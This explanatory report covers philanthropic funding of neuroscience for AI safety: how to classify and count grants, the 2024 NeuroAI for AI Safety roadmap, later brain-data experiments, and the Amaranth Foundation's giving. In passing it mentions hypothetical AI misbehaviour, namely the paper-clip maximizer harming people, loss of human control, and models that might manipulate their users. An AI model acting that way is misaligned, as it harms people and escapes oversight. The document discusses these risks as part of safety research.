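# Philanthropic Funding of Neuroscience for AI Safety

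## What counts as neuroscience funded for AI safety

Philanthropic funding of neuroscience for AI safety is money that private donors give to brain research because they expect the results to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) less dangerous. The few donors include the Amaranth Foundation, a funder of longevity and neuroscience research according to *NeuroAI for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong; the Astera Institute, which has a programme in brain-inspired AI; and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that makes smaller grants. They fund varied work, including mapping the wiring of brains and training AI models on brain scans. Many other funders support very similar laboratory work for other reasons, so any estimate of the field's size depends on the rule used to decide which funding counts.

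### The basic terms

AI safety is research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse by criminals and, in the most extreme case, loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, illustrates the problem with a well-known hypothetical in which an AI system told to make as many paper clips as possible might keep going even when its methods injure people.

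Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, layers of interconnected nodes loosely inspired by biological neurons. A network learns by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between nodes. Engineers don't set the weights by hand, so the people who train a model often cannot tell why it behaves as it does. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Neuroscientists have faced much the same problem with brains for far longer, and the two fields now borrow methods from each other.

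NeuroAI is the broader field of research that uses findings, data or methods from neuroscience to build or understand AI, or the reverse. Most of its advocates do not discuss safety. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) recommend it as a way to improve the scope and efficiency of AI algorithms and to change how scientists understand computation in the brain. An April paper with the same title, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), draws on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. It lists three gaps in current AI that neuroscience might fill: AI systems cannot interact with the physical world, they learn in ways that leave them brittle, and they use too much energy and data. Brittleness is also a safety problem, but reducing the electricity an AI system uses makes it cheaper to run without obviously making it safer.

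Several of the projects that donors defend on safety grounds try to map or copy brains. A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them. Whole brain emulation would produce a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as the brain does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides that task into recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and building and embodying the emulation. A connectome supplies only the structure, and not all of it, because a modeller also needs the molecular details that determine how strong each connection is. Ordinary brain scans cannot replace a connectome because they cannot resolve individual neurons.

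Digital twins and lo-fi emulations are cheaper than full brain emulations. A digital twin is a model trained on recordings from all or part of a brain to predict its responses to new inputs. A lo-fi emulation uses neural and behavioural data to imitate a brain or a person without copying the full physical structure.

The case for studying brains starts from the fact that humans are the only known general intelligence, and a broadly cooperative one. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) add in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that people cope with situations far from their past experience, explore the world safely and grasp what a speaker means. If these abilities come from the brain's architecture and learning rules, researchers who understood the brain might be able to build some of them into machines. As an example of what machines lack, The Transmitter describes how adding noise too faint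 for a person to notice makes an image classifier confidently label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. Mineault and colleagues accept that humans also wage war and favour their own kind, and they propose copying only selected traits, such as robust perception.

### A test based on the funder's reason

Three questions are enough to classify the funding: what reason the funder gives for it, whether the funder chooses projects for that reason, and whether the funder restricts the money to that purpose.

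Safety-first money is funding whose main stated reason and selection criterion is AI safety. Mixed-purpose money is funding for which AI safety is one of several stated reasons. General neuroscience money has no stated AI safety reason, even if its results prove useful for safety. An unrestricted gift to an institute with many lines of research counts as mixed-purpose, even if the donor hoped it would support safety work, because the institute may spend it on any of its research. If the institute does only safety work, the gift counts as safety-first. A narrow total includes only safety-first money, and a wide total also includes mixed-purpose money.

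Foreign-aid statisticians have used a rule of this kind for more than two decades to measure how much aid serves the environment, since a single farm or clinic project may have several purposes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects the data, has donors score each project. Under the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), an environmental objective is "principal" if the donor would not have funded the project without it. It is "significant" if the donor had other main objectives but shaped the project partly around this one, and "not targeted" if neither holds. Donors score the objectives in the project's documents, so beneficial side effects do not count. The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), which publishes a shared data format for aid, phrases the test for a principal objective as a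 question in its *Policy Significance*: "Would the activity have been undertaken without this objective?"

The three scores correspond fairly well to safety-first, mixed-purpose and general money. The OECD also advises donors that a vague declaration of intent points towards "not targeted". By the same logic, money counts as mixed-purpose only if the funder gives safety as a reason for paying. A remark in a press release that a brain atlas "could even help with AI safety" is not enough, because it only describes a hoped-for bonus.

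A test of stated reasons has weaknesses. It measures what donors want, which may have little to do with what helps. It also gives laboratories an incentive to describe their existing plans as safety research once safety money is available, and foundations can do the same with their existing grants. The question about selection catches some of this relabeling, since a funder that adds a safety paragraph to its website but chooses projects as before has not made AI safety its criterion. The test also puts brain-research grants with no published reason in the general class by default, although some of them probably had a safety motive that the donor never wrote down. The OECD, by contrast, keeps a separate blank score for projects that nobody has assessed.

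The alternative would be to count research by its usefulness for safety. Nobody can measure that yet, so one expert's total could easily be many times another's.

### One laboratory, several funders

In an OECD example from health care, the reason for a project affects whether it counts as climate adaptation. A donor pays to improve a health system's capacity to treat water-borne diseases. The project counts if it responds to a rise in those diseases from climate change, but not if its documents never mention climate change, even though the doctors may treat the same patients.

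The same is true of a hypothetical neuroscience grant. Suppose a laboratory asks for $2 million to record thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The team would train a digital twin on the recordings, then test whether the twin is harder to fool with doctored images than an ordinary vision model.

The same $2 million research project could fall into any of three categories, depending on its funder's purpose. An AI safety foundation might fund it through a call for research on AI systems that resist manipulation, with reviewers ranking proposals by how much they could contribute to that goal and a contract tying the money to the project. That grant would be safety-first and count toward both the narrow and the wide totals. A brain-research foundation might instead fund it through a programme aimed at treatments for blindness, basic knowledge and safer AI, with reviewers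 weighing all three. That grant would be mixed-purpose and count only toward the wide total. If the funder were an eye-disease charity that never mentions AI, the grant would be general and count toward neither total.

The AI safety foundation could also give its $2 million to the university's neuroscience institute as general support, hoping that this laboratory gets it. That gift would be mixed-purpose because the institute also studies sleep and stroke. Later events don't change how a grant is classified. If safety researchers adopt the eye charity's digital twin as a standard tool five years later, the charity's grant still counts as general money.

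Real cases are sometimes about as clear as the invented ones. The Foresight Institute gives AI safety as the reason for its call for proposals, the *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, and asks each project to show "a clear path" towards safer AI. Grantees report their spending against agreed milestones, so the grant passes on all three questions. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) aims to build a detailed digital model of the human brain from large-scale brain imaging, which is similar to work that a safety funder might support. But its stated goal is to speed up neuroscience research and clinical care, so money for it counts as general neuroscience funding.

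### Three accounting traps

Once funding has been classified, the most common mistake in counting it is to treat a commitment, which is a promise of money often spread over many years, as money already paid. The newsletter issue *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (Neurotech Futures, 2026) reports that Astera has committed more than $1 billion over ten years to research, fellowships and investments, so the total is not one year's spending and not all of it is grants. Smaller awards may not be paid in full either, because the Foresight Institute may fund longer or larger projects in instalments, with the later ones contingent on progress.

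US private foundations file an annual return, Form 990-PF, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF*, a foundation lists the grants it paid during the year separately from the grants it approved that year for future payment. If a foundation approves a $3 million grant in 2024 and pays it in three equal annual parts, its 2024 return shows $1 million paid and $2 million approved for later. The next two returns each show $1 million paid. Adding both lists across the three years counts $2 million twice and gives a total of $5 million. Counting only payments, each in the year it was made, avoids this error.

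Even the meaning of "grants paid" can depend on the accounting method. A foundation using accrual accounting may record a grant when it promises the money, while one using cash accounting records it when it pays. Cash figures are the ones to compare, but according to the IRS's *SOI Tax Stats*, the agency's statistical tables on foundations use them in some places and a mix of cash and accrual figures in others.

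Double counting arises when one funder passes money to another. US law makes this routine, because a private foundation can count a gift to another private foundation towards its compulsory annual payout only if the recipient distributes the full amount by the end of its next tax year. In an IRS example, Foundation Y gives Foundation X $1,000 in 2023, and X must pay it out by the end of 2024. Both foundations then truthfully report a $1,000 grant, and the duplicate is hard to spot because the two grants may appear in different years.

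A pooled fund creates the same risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research in general. AISI puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. A tally that lists the fund and OpenAI's contribution as separate items reaches £32.6 million because it counts the £5.6 million twice. Counting each sum once, where it reaches the researchers, and recording the original donor only as its source avoids this error.

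A foundation's investments can be mistaken for gifts. A program-related investment is a loan or a purchase of shares that a foundation makes primarily for a charitable purpose, with no substantial aim of earning income. The IRS has foundations list these investments separately from grants, but lets them count towards the compulsory payout. Adler & Colvin's *Expenditure responsibility a primer and ten puzzling problems*, a guide from a law firm for non-profits, explains that under one set of tax rules the word "grant" covers program-related loans and equity. A foundation can therefore buy shares in a brain-mapping company and correctly report a grant. The difference matters because a borrower repays a loan and shares may rise in value, so the foundation can later spend the same money again. Investments should therefore be listed separately and left out of any total of gifts.

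### Whose money it is, and what the records show

Philanthropy is only one source of funds for this kind of research. In February 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited applications on NeuroAI through its *BRAIN Initiative* (2026), which presents the work as a way to advance neuroscience. A philanthropic total excludes government money, whatever its purpose. It also excludes commercial money, which would far exceed everything else. In part of 2026 alone, by Neurotech Futures' count, investors put more than $700 million into 25 companies that make implanted brain-computer interfaces.

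A recipient can draw on more than one of these sources. Forest Neurotech, which develops ultrasound tools for imaging the whole brain, is a focused research organization, a time-limited non-profit with a full-time team that builds one scientific tool or dataset. Neurotech Futures traces Forest's support to Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches such organizations, and to a grant from the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Forest's team then helped found Merge Labs, a separate company that launched with $252 million in commercial funding. That money is Merge's, not Forest's. Funding has to be classified payment by payment, because a single label for an organization would be wrong for much of its money. OpenAI may receive no shares for its contribution to the Alignment Project, but it sells AI systems and has a commercial interest in aligning them, so it is cleaner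 to show such company gifts separately.

Tax filings are the best public record of grant amounts. A US private foundation must let anyone inspect its returns, which list each recipient and the amount given. Returns are not due until the 15th day of the fifth month after the tax year ends, and the IRS grants an automatic extension on request, so in December 2026 the latest full calendar year on file is 2025.

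Filings are much less informative about why a grant was made. The IRS asks for more detail about a grant's purpose than "scientific", but it gives "for fellowships" as an example of a sufficient entry. An entry such as "for neuroscience research" would presumably be enough, though it omits the funder's reason, which is the one fact the three-way test needs. A foundation reports research by its own staff as an expense, not in its list of grants, and describes only its four largest direct programmes. Individual donors file no public list of their gifts. Others use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, and the charity's public return does not link each grant to the donor.

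Grant databases and announcements fill part of the gap because funders use them to explain their grants. But funders choose what to include in their own databases, and they tend to announce large multi-year commitments rather than the payments that follow. Some sources omit amounts. For example, the Foresight Institute's call for proposals lists grantees only by name and affiliation. Anyone estimating this funding has to take the reason for a grant from an announcement and the amount from a tax return, then match the two by recipient and date. If either is missing, they have to leave the grant out or guess the missing information.

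## The 2024 roadmap that set out the research case

The most detailed argument for spending AI safety money on brain research is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that Mineault and colleagues released in November 2024 and revised in April 2025. They wrote it for neuroscientists whose work might bear on AI safety and for AI safety funders who are considering neuroscience. Many of the ideas in it had previously appeared only in white papers, blog posts and short talks.

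Three of the roadmap's fifteen authors, including Patrick Mineault, list the Amaranth Foundation as an affiliation, and others work at organisations that Amaranth funds. The acknowledgements thank James Fickel, Amaranth's founder. The authors therefore stand to gain if funders agree with them, and the roadmap is not an independent review. Adam Marblestone, for instance, works at Convergent Research, which launches focused research organizations, and the roadmap recommends such organizations as one possible way to run its larger projects. These interests don't make the technical analysis wrong, and some of its conclusions are discouraging for the authors' own field.

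### How the roadmap judges a proposal

The framework comes from the AI company DeepMind, which in 2018 divided technical safety into robustness, specification and assurance. A robust system copes with unexpected inputs, or at least fails gracefully. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, not just what they say. Assurance is the ability to check that the system works as intended, for example by examining its internals. A few of the proposals involve copying an entire mind. Mineault and colleagues label these "simulation" because a faithful copy of a safe mind would help with all three problems.

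The roadmap then assesses each proposal in four steps. It first describes what the proposal would involve, because some exist only as concepts. Second, it identifies which safety risk the proposal would reduce, with a preference for ideas that would not greatly increase what AI systems can do. Third, it assesses feasibility based on the tasks, animals, brain areas, recording equipment and quantity of data the work would need. Finally, it recommends research or tools to fill the gaps.

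The roadmap doesn't scrutinise all eight proposals equally. Its analysis of digital twins includes fitted curves and new simulations, but advocates assessed two of the other proposals themselves. Six researchers who favour new cognitive architectures wrote the chapter on that idea, and Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory wrote the one on his own evolutionary curriculum.

The preference for safety over capability is also hard to apply. Zador is a corresponding author of the April 2026 paper *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which recommends learning from brains mainly to give AI abilities it still lacks. In a short passage on safety, the paper warns about two features that human brains also have: systems that keep learning after release would be harder to certify, and systems that model emotions might manipulate their users.

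### Digital twins of sensory systems

This proposal addresses robustness, particularly to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, like the chihuahua photograph. Larger models and datasets help less than one might hope. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust classifiers on two standard sets of small images took about as much computing power to train as the language model GPT-3.5, and still did worse than people.

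Researchers train a sensory twin on recordings of thousands of neurons in an animal's visual cortex, made while the animal looks at thousands of images. The network's core, shared by all the neurons, turns each image into features, and a separate readout for each neuron weights those features to predict how fast that neuron fires. Researchers would then analyze the twin to learn how the brain forms stable representations, and build such representations into AI systems.

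To estimate how much recording this takes, the authors combined ten studies and fitted a curve:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

FEVE, the fraction of explainable variance explained, measures how much of a neuron's predictable behaviour the twin captures. The recording time is t, the constants a and c come from the data, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because time enters as a logarithm, each further gain in accuracy requires multiplying the recording time. Reaching a FEVE of 80% would take about 3 hours in the macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in the mouse's, and 26 hours in V4, a later stage of the macaque's visual system. A single session with the best current electrodes lasts 3 to 4 hours.

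Pooling data from several animals reduces the amount of recording needed from each one. In one study, a core trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice let researchers model a new mouse from 16 minutes of recording as accurately as from 76 minutes of that mouse's data alone. However, the core improves slowly as data is added. The fitted value of a is 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core, so a tenfold increase in data changes the core's term in the equation only about an eighth as much as the readout's.

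The roadmap concludes that good digital twins of visual areas in mice and macaques are feasible with current technology, while human twins are more speculative. But most of the studies tested their twins on images similar to the training images, so the results may not hold for adversarial examples, which are designed to be different.

The roadmap expresses much less confidence that a twin would pass on the brain's robustness. In four earlier studies, researchers used animal recordings to adjust image classifiers and reported accuracy gains of 9% to 37% on corrupted or doctored images. They usually compared the adjusted classifiers with ordinary ones. A fairer comparison would be with adversarial training, still the most successful defence, in which engineers train a model on doctored examples.

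Mineault and colleagues made that comparison in a simulation, using a robust artificial network as the "teacher" in place of the brain. A "student" network learned either from the teacher's answers alone or from its answers and its internal activity. On a simple digit-recognition task with little data, the student trained only on answers classified 45% of doctored examples correctly. Matching the teacher's activity raised this to 62%, but adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point, which engineers could also get by roughly doubling the computing power. Brain recordings are noisy, and in a second test, on small photographs, the benefit shrank and then disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's activity.

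The 2024 roadmap concludes that there is only a "rather narrow" direct path from neural data to robust AI. A more promising route, it argues, is to learn how brains achieve robustness and design new algorithms based on that. This would require neuroscientists to measure how neurons respond to adversarial images, which existing datasets mostly leave out.

### Simulated animals and simulated brains

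An embodied digital twin would simulate the whole animal. Researchers would train a model on brain recordings, movements and body measurements to predict what the animal does next, then place it in a virtual body in a virtual world. In one early version, a network learned to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats move, and its internal activity came to resemble activity in the control circuits of real rats. The eventual aim is a digital twin of a human that shares human caution and cooperation.

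Mineault and colleagues expect considerable progress within a few years, helped by roughly 100,000 hours of freely available neural recordings. They are less sure about safety. An embodied twin is built with much the same methods as a language model, so it is safer only if brain data and a body push it towards human-like solutions that behavioural data alone would not. They admit that this assumption is difficult to evaluate.

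Biophysically detailed models are built from the bottom up, combining a connectome with measurements of neurons' electrical and chemical properties to produce a cell-by-cell simulation. This would ultimately amount to whole brain emulation. The roadmap calls this perhaps the most direct route to human-like AI, but a very difficult one that has generally looked unappealing over periods shorter than seven years. Data are the main bottleneck, since no method can measure the physiology of every cell in one brain. The models are also slow to run, with one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 neurons taking about 500 hours of processor time to simulate.

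### Cognitive models, brain-data training and evolution

The plan for better cognitive architectures is one of three proposals that rely less on detailed recordings of neurons. It would start from human behaviour on a very large set of tasks, such as video games and psychology experiments. Researchers would train one model to predict what people do, another to write a readable program that explains the behaviour, and a third to carry out the reasoning efficiently. Engineers could inspect each part of the system separately, which helps with assurance. Its advocates say that today's technology is sufficient, although the data, the computing power and a new programming language would be expensive. They cite abstract puzzles that people solved and language models did not as signs of a missing human ingredient. AI models have since caught up on many such puzzles, so that part of the argument needs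 new examples.

Another proposal aims to improve specification and robustness by fine-tuning AI systems on brain data, which means training an existing model further so that its internal activity matches the brain activity of people doing the same task. A brain scan may contain information about how someone reached a decision, whereas behaviour shows only the decision. That information might help with moral judgement or intentions that people can't easily explain. Mineault and colleagues require brain data either to reveal something that behaviour can't or to supply information more cheaply. They use 10 bits per second as a benchmark for behaviour. The best speech decoding from implanted electrodes reached about 13 bits per second, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, about 7, and functional ultrasound under 0.1, although from a very small volume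 of brain. In 2024 they knew of no clear demonstration relevant to AI safety. One group had fine-tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no effect, possibly because it had too little data.

Zador's evolutionary curriculum needs simulated environments more than recordings. Artificial agents would first learn to move, then to deal with predators and prey, then to cooperate and use tools, roughly in the order that animals did. Each generation would pass on to the next what it had learned, using a compressed "genome" that should keep general skills and discard quirks. The safety problem is again specification. Zador wants to prevent "alien errors", such as calling a cow a camel because it is standing on sand, and hopes that shared foundations would make AI systems as easy to live with as domesticated animals.

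Checking a design in stages can greatly shorten the search for it. Suppose a designer must get 20 yes-or-no choices right. Trying every combination takes about a million attempts (2^20), but if the designer can confirm the answer after every four choices, five searches of 16 combinations each are enough, or 80 attempts. This works only if the designer knows the correct intermediate stages, and evolutionary history gives only an outline of them. Zador gives detailed tests for the resulting agents but no estimate of how likely the platform is to work.

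### Inferring the brain's reward functions

An animal or a machine that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, a rule that scores what happens. If scientists could work out the brain's reward functions, engineers might copy those behind caution and kindness into AI systems and leave out those behind aggression. Mineault and colleagues apply this idea to the paper-clip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that makes as many paper clips as it can. Many human drives weaken as people satisfy them: water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being rewarding once they have drunk enough. A machine with drives like these would stop making paper clips long before it ran out of raw material.

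One way to look for the brain's objective is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network most resembles the brain. This has not been precise enough. Scores on Brain-Score, a public benchmark of such resemblance in vision, had barely changed in the six years before the roadmap. In a study of people listening to podcasts in English, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German matched the listeners' brain responses equally well, so the match can't show which objective the brain pursues.

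Dopamine offers a more direct approach. Many dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error, the gap between what an animal got and what it expected. In the simplest model the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) is the value the animal expected from its old situation, V(s′) is the value it expects from its new one, and γ is a discount for delay. Someone who knew the other terms could solve for r. Ignoring the discount, if an animal expected 5 units, now expects 3 more, and its dopamine neurons signal an error of +2, then it has just received a reward of 4.

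Reward is more complicated in actual brains, where dopamine neurons carry several kinds of signal, and hunger and other internal states alter those signals. What people find rewarding also changes over a lifetime, and many human rewards, such as money, are learned. Songbirds provide the clearest example of a learned reward. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own attempt goes better than expected.

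Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work the roadmap summarises, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and parts of the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It makes up about 96% of the brain by Byrnes's estimate and learns from scratch during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genome and supplies the rewards that train the rest. On this view, the adult cortex is too complicated to decipher and is also the wrong place to look for the origin of human values. Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out how the small innate circuits behind social and moral feelings function, so that engineers can install edited versions in future AI.

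In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a summary of revisions to the original series, Byrnes responds to a senior AI safety funder who believed that people get their sense of justice from reason alone. Byrnes argues that learning algorithms don't develop motives out of nowhere. If programmers set every reward to zero in MuZero, an AI system that learns to play games, it will act at random forever. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as others control aggression. Byrnes adds that the cortex by itself learns only descriptions of how the world is, and that by Hume's law, no such description can establish how the world ought to be.

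The weakest point is the claim that the cortex starts from scratch. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum to reject it, because they believe that people are born with specialised mental machinery. The roadmap's proposals for cognitive architectures and an evolutionary curriculum also fit poorly with the claim, since the first depends on innate knowledge and the second on wiring rules in the genome. If Byrnes is right, a donor interested in human values should pay for studies of the hypothalamus before large recordings of the cortex.

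The argument also depends on what kind of AI turns out to be dangerous. Byrnes is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns as the brain does, from an explicit reward function, and considers today's language models a very different kind of algorithm because most of their abilities come from imitating text. A map of human social drives might be of little use for systems descended from language models.

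Mineault and colleagues call the approach promising but challenging. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour work only in small, simplified settings, and data on innate rewards are scarce outside songbirds, flies and some rodent behaviours.

### Neuroscience methods for interpretability

This proposal needs no new brain data. Researchers apply methods developed for studying brains to the weights and activity of an AI model to audit or correct it. The proposal addresses assurance and has more results so far than the others.

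In an early example, researchers found units in an image classifier that seemed to detect curves. They studied these units much as physiologists had studied cells in the visual cortex, identifying the images that excited each unit most, then presenting curves at many angles and plotting the responses. To test their explanation, they set the weights of a small circuit by hand, and it reproduced their main findings.

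Single units proved less informative in language models, where most respond to several unrelated concepts. Estimates of the share of units with one clear meaning range from 0% to 35%. Neuroscientists had run into the same problem and begun to study patterns across populations of neurons. Interpretability researchers made a similar change with sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The method resembles sparse coding, an older idea from vision science. Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see its effect. When they strengthened one for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude, its responses kept returning to the bridge.

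The approach clearly works, but it may not need more neuroscience. Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful lessons. Many neuroscience methods are designed to handle noisy, partial recordings, whereas AI researchers can read every weight and activation exactly. Mineault and colleagues see more unexplored potential in using AI interpretability to study brains. For safety, they suggest trying methods from connectomics and the study of dynamical systems, and building models with separate modules that are easier to interpret.

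Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability alone for brain-like AGI. Such a system might have millions of learned concepts, and they would keep changing as it learned. A company that kept pausing its system to check these concepts could lose to a competitor that didn't.

### What brain data has done for AI models since 2025

Newer experiments have tested some of these ideas. The term "brain alignment" can be misleading, because in this literature it means a statistical similarity between a model's internal activity and a brain's, not that the model pursues what people intend.

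The most encouraging evidence for the roadmap comes from vision research. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), researchers trained image classifiers while pushing a late layer of each network to match human brain activity in one of seven visual areas. The classifiers became harder to fool, and matching areas later in the brain's processing sequence produced larger gains. Some earlier work had suggested that this robustness comes from relying on an image's coarse features, but the study separates robustness from that reliance.

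However, general resemblance to the brain is a weak guide to robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared vision models' scores on 106 benchmarks with their resistance to adversarial attacks. Similarity to neural activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Ordinary task performance explained up to 27%, though only against the weakest attacks.

Making a network robust does not reliably make it brain-like. The roadmap cites studies in which robust networks matched brains better than ordinary ones. But in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), nine adversarially trained networks closely resembled one another but diverged from activity in two visual areas of the macaque. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) raises a similar doubt about behaviour, because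 a network can resist doctored images without sorting objects as people do.

The most awkward finding for digital twins comes from *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which compared several network-based models that predicted brain responses about equally well. Changes to an image too small to see drastically shifted the predictions. Only models built on adversarially trained networks had brain-like patterns of sensitivity. A twin can therefore predict brain responses accurately and still inherit the fragility of its underlying network. In these models, robustness came from adversarial training, the method that brain data would have to improve on.

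Work on language has produced more consistent gains, but the gains are in ability. "Brain-tuning" means training a model further on brain scans of people listening or watching. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) combined scans from several people and needed only a fifth as much fMRI data to match the model to brain activity. The model also improved at tasks that depend on meaning. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) used scans of people watching the sitcom *Friends*. Its models got better at detecting sarcasm, even in clips from other shows, but not at judging sentiment and emotion in a different kind of video.

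*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) took the opposite approach, removing language models' similarity to brain activity, and the models became worse at language. Adding similarity helped in most settings, but the original model still did better in some.

These results make it more plausible that brain data contains something useful to AI, but they provide little evidence about safety. A model that is better at sarcasm might follow its users' intentions more faithfully, or it might be better at manipulating them. The roadmap reported no effect on the harder test, which involved moral decisions.

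### Projects for coordinated funding

Mineault and colleagues pick out five projects that they think a national laboratory, a focused research organization, a non-profit or an ambitious start-up could pursue within seven years, or by about the end of 2031:

- neural interfaces that record much more data, including long-lasting electrodes and functional ultrasound
- large recordings of animals and people behaving naturally
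- detailed virtual animals with bodies and environments, which could also host the evolutionary curriculum
- reconstructions of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simplified simulation of the whole mouse cortex
- large general-purpose models of neural activity across many species

The 2024 roadmap leaves three other tasks to ordinary academic research: using neural data to improve robustness, developing better interpretability tools, and creating benchmarks for human-like representations.

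The roadmap doesn't estimate the cost of any of the five projects. It gives costs only for connectomes, in a separate chapter, and doesn't rank the eight proposals. A donor with $10 million could learn from it what is missing but not what that sum would buy. The list also emphasises tools over the questions closest to human values. Inferring reward functions appears in neither group, although better recordings would help with it.

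### Whether neuroscience is too slow

The obvious objection is that advanced AI will arrive before neuroscience has much to offer. The roadmap supplies the numbers for it. Mineault and colleagues collected 151 papers and estimated how fast the number of neurons that scientists can record at once has grown since 1990. With electrophysiology, which detects electrical signals through electrodes, it doubles every 5.2 years. With calcium imaging, in which a microscope tracks molecules that glow when neurons are active, it doubles every 1.6 years. The computing power behind AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Something that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(5/d) over five years:

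| | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded by electrophysiology | 5.2 years | 1.9 times |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 8.7 times |
| AI computing power, slower estimate | 10 months | 64 times |
| AI computing power, faster estimate | 6 months | 1,024 times |

Even on the slower estimate, AI computing power grows about 7 times as much as imaging capacity and 33 times as much as electrode capacity. On the faster estimate, it grows about 117 and 526 times as much, respectively. The roadmap says that AI's pace dwarfs that of neuroscience. It projects that imaging will reach 10 million neurons by 2035, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

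These figures don't settle the matter, because researchers can record more neurons without understanding the brain better. The interpretability proposal doesn't depend on neuron counts, and Byrnes's would need detailed study of a few small structures. The outlook for digital twins is worse than the table suggests, because their accuracy improves with the logarithm of the data, and an 8.7-fold increase is only about three doublings. Scientists also need time to interpret what they record. One of the roadmap's authors acknowledges in The Transmitter that researchers still don't understand why people resist adversarial examples or how they balance competing rewards.

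Mineault and colleagues offer two replies. One is that the trend is not fixed. They think electrophysiology could double every two years with enough money and a concerted effort. It would then grow 5.7-fold over five years instead of 1.9-fold, but would still be far behind AI.

They also reply that the money would do good even if the work came too late to influence AI, because better tools and datasets would speed up neuroscience and help bring new brain technologies into medicine. This is a reasonable argument for a donor who cares about both brain research and AI safety. It is weaker for a donor whose only goal is AI safety, because a treatment for Parkinson's disease doesn't make AI systems safer, and the same money could have paid for safety work with quicker results.

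## The Amaranth Foundation's grants and investments

The Amaranth Foundation, which employs the roadmap's lead author, has always had goals other than AI safety. James Fickel founded it in 2021 because he was interested in ageing, and he has put most of his money into companies rather than grants. He began donating to neuroscience later, and only part of that giving has a stated safety reason.

### From cryptocurrency to brain research

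According to Vance's Bloomberg profile, *Eight years ago, this crypto billionaire went all in on Ethereum* (2024), Fickel was 25 when he put $400,000 from software work and stock trading into the cryptocurrency ether in 2016. A coin cost about 80 cents, so he got roughly 500,000. If he had kept them all, they would have been worth over $1.5 billion at the November 2024 price of more than $3,000 each.

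By 2020 Fickel was tired of cryptocurrency. He moved from San Francisco to Austin, read about the science of ageing, and began emailing start-up founders to ask how he should spend his money. He hired Alex Colville, then a doctoral student in genetics at Stanford, as his main partner in choosing investments. Their early investments included a company developing drugs to lengthen dogs' lives and another trying to clear plaque from arteries. The foundation then expanded into Alzheimer's disease and mental health, and later into brain science more broadly.

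Joanne Peng, who succeeded Colville as chief of staff and is now research director, led the foundation's support for its best-known neuroscience projects. Patrick Mineault runs its NeuroAI work. The foundation's home page, *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience*, describes his focus as creating a path to safe AI by learning from the brain.

Fickel told Vance that nobody really knows which increases in AI ability are safe. He wants AI systems to have values similar to humans' and to represent the world in similar ways. He also wants developers to keep AI's abilities close to those of humans until they know how to design more powerful minds safely.

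### What the totals include

Amaranth says it has given nearly $100 million in grants and made over $250 million in early-stage investments. It made the investments with Starbloom Capital, a sister organisation that backs longevity biotechnology, NeuroAI and other emerging industries. Both figures cover longevity as well as neuroscience, and the investments include companies unrelated to either, so neither figure measures spending on AI safety.

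An undated copy of the Amaranth Foundation's home page gives a lower total of over $50 million "donated and committed" to research on NeuroAI, brain ageing, the genetics of centenarians and neurotechnology. This total includes money promised as well as money paid. The $100 million figure may be higher because it includes later grants or covers more kinds of grant.

Vance reported that Fickel had already invested more than $200 million in start-ups and university laboratories, much of it in shares. Live Forever Club's *Crypto millionaire funds cutting-edge brain research and longevity science* (2024), a summary of Vance's profile, changed this to "committing $200 million", so anyone relying on the summary would expect him to spend another $200 million.

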